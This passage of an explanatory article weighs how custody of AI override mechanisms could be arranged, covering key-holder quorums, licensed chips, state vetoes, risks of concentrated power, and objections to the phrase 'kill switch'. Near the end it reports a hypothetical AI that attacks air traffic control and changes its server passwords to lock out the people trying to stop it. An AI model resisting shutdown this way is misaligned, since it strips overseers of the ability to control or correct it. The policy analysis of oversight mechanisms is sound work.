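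Independent bodies have so far received access or an advisory role, but no keys. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, but the arrangement is voluntary. Connecticut will let up to five independent organisations verify AI models in a trial from 2027 to 2030, but they will have no power to examine a company that declines to take part. An independent body with a key but no right to inspect would rely on the developer to tell it when to use the key.

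If several states must jointly order a stop, the system keeps running while they disagree. If they must instead jointly renew a licence that the chips need to run, the chips stop when the states fail to agree, and any state with a veto can shut down a rival's cluster by doing nothing. Letting each state order a stop within its own borders may work better in emergencies. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, without needing any other country's agreement.

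The laboratory could combine some of these options by using the group of seven key-holders from the earlier calculation, in which two can stop a run, four can permit one and five can change the rules. If it kept three keys and gave two each to a regulator and an independent institute, any of the three institutions could stop a run alone, but the laboratory could not start one alone. The regulator and the institute could together provide the four signatures needed to permit a run, including when the government had seized the building. Requiring five signatures for a permission would prevent that but make lockouts more frequent.

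Changes to the rules are harder to arrange. If five signatures are enough, the laboratory can join with either partner to remove the other. If six are required, all three institutions must agree, which protects an inconvenient partner but also lets a partner that abuses its position block its own removal. A law that fixed the regulator's place and let a court replace its key-holders would reduce both problems, but it would also make the court part of the effective authority.

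### When an override concentrates power

The greatest danger in custody of an override is that it could help a few people control everyone else. The power to stop models is less worrying than the power to permit them, because someone who can only stop a model cannot put it to work. Whoever can permit models to run decides whose AI runs. If one small group controlled the licences for most of the world's advanced chips, it could keep its own systems running and refuse licences to competitors, political opponents or other countries. It might do this without breaking any rules, particularly if it could also change them.

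A large quorum is weak protection if all the key-holders want the same thing. The holders should come from institutions with conflicting interests, and the group's own AI systems should need permission on the same terms as everyone else's. Publishing every permission and refusal would help outsiders notice favouritism, though some security decisions would have to stay secret for a time.

Letting each laboratory keep its own keys, with no common authority, would probably concentrate power least. But no outsider could then stop a laboratory that refused to stop, which is the problem engineers proposed licensed chips to solve. A worldwide override would concentrate some power, and anyone who wants one should be able to explain why those who control it would be less dangerous than the systems they could stop.

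### Objections to the phrase "kill switch"

Perez supports laws for stopping AI but thinks the phrase "kill switch" misleads lawmakers because it suggests one machine with one button. An AI agent may depend on a model, tools, servers, chips and electricity that different companies control. This objection applies most strongly to the breaker in a single data centre and to the Kill Switch Act, whose orders would go only to the company that operates the model. Licensed chips could stop AI in more places but would not affect tasks that an agent had already started elsewhere. Perez would require everyone who controls one of these parts to have a working way to stop it, which would include breakers and chips without relying on any one of them.

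The phrase can also hide who is responsible. An AI agent can act only because people gave it accounts, tools and permission to use them, and a switch shifts attention from those decisions to the person holding the key. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system without having real control over it. The laboratory's key-holders would be in that position if managers sent them requests they could not evaluate and blamed them when an approved run went wrong.

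The law should make the company responsible for having a working stop mechanism and protect key-holders who use it in good faith. California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk. Those laws cover reporting, so a key-holder who halted an expensive run might need separate protection.

Other opponents think a kill switch would itself be dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes that claim in its headline. The danger that an attacker could seize a switch is greatest for chips that all depend on one licensing authority, and smaller under the Kill Switch Act, which would leave each company with its own controls.

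The article opens with a hypothetical AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. This scenario is a good argument against relying on a software-only shutdown, which the bill would allow.
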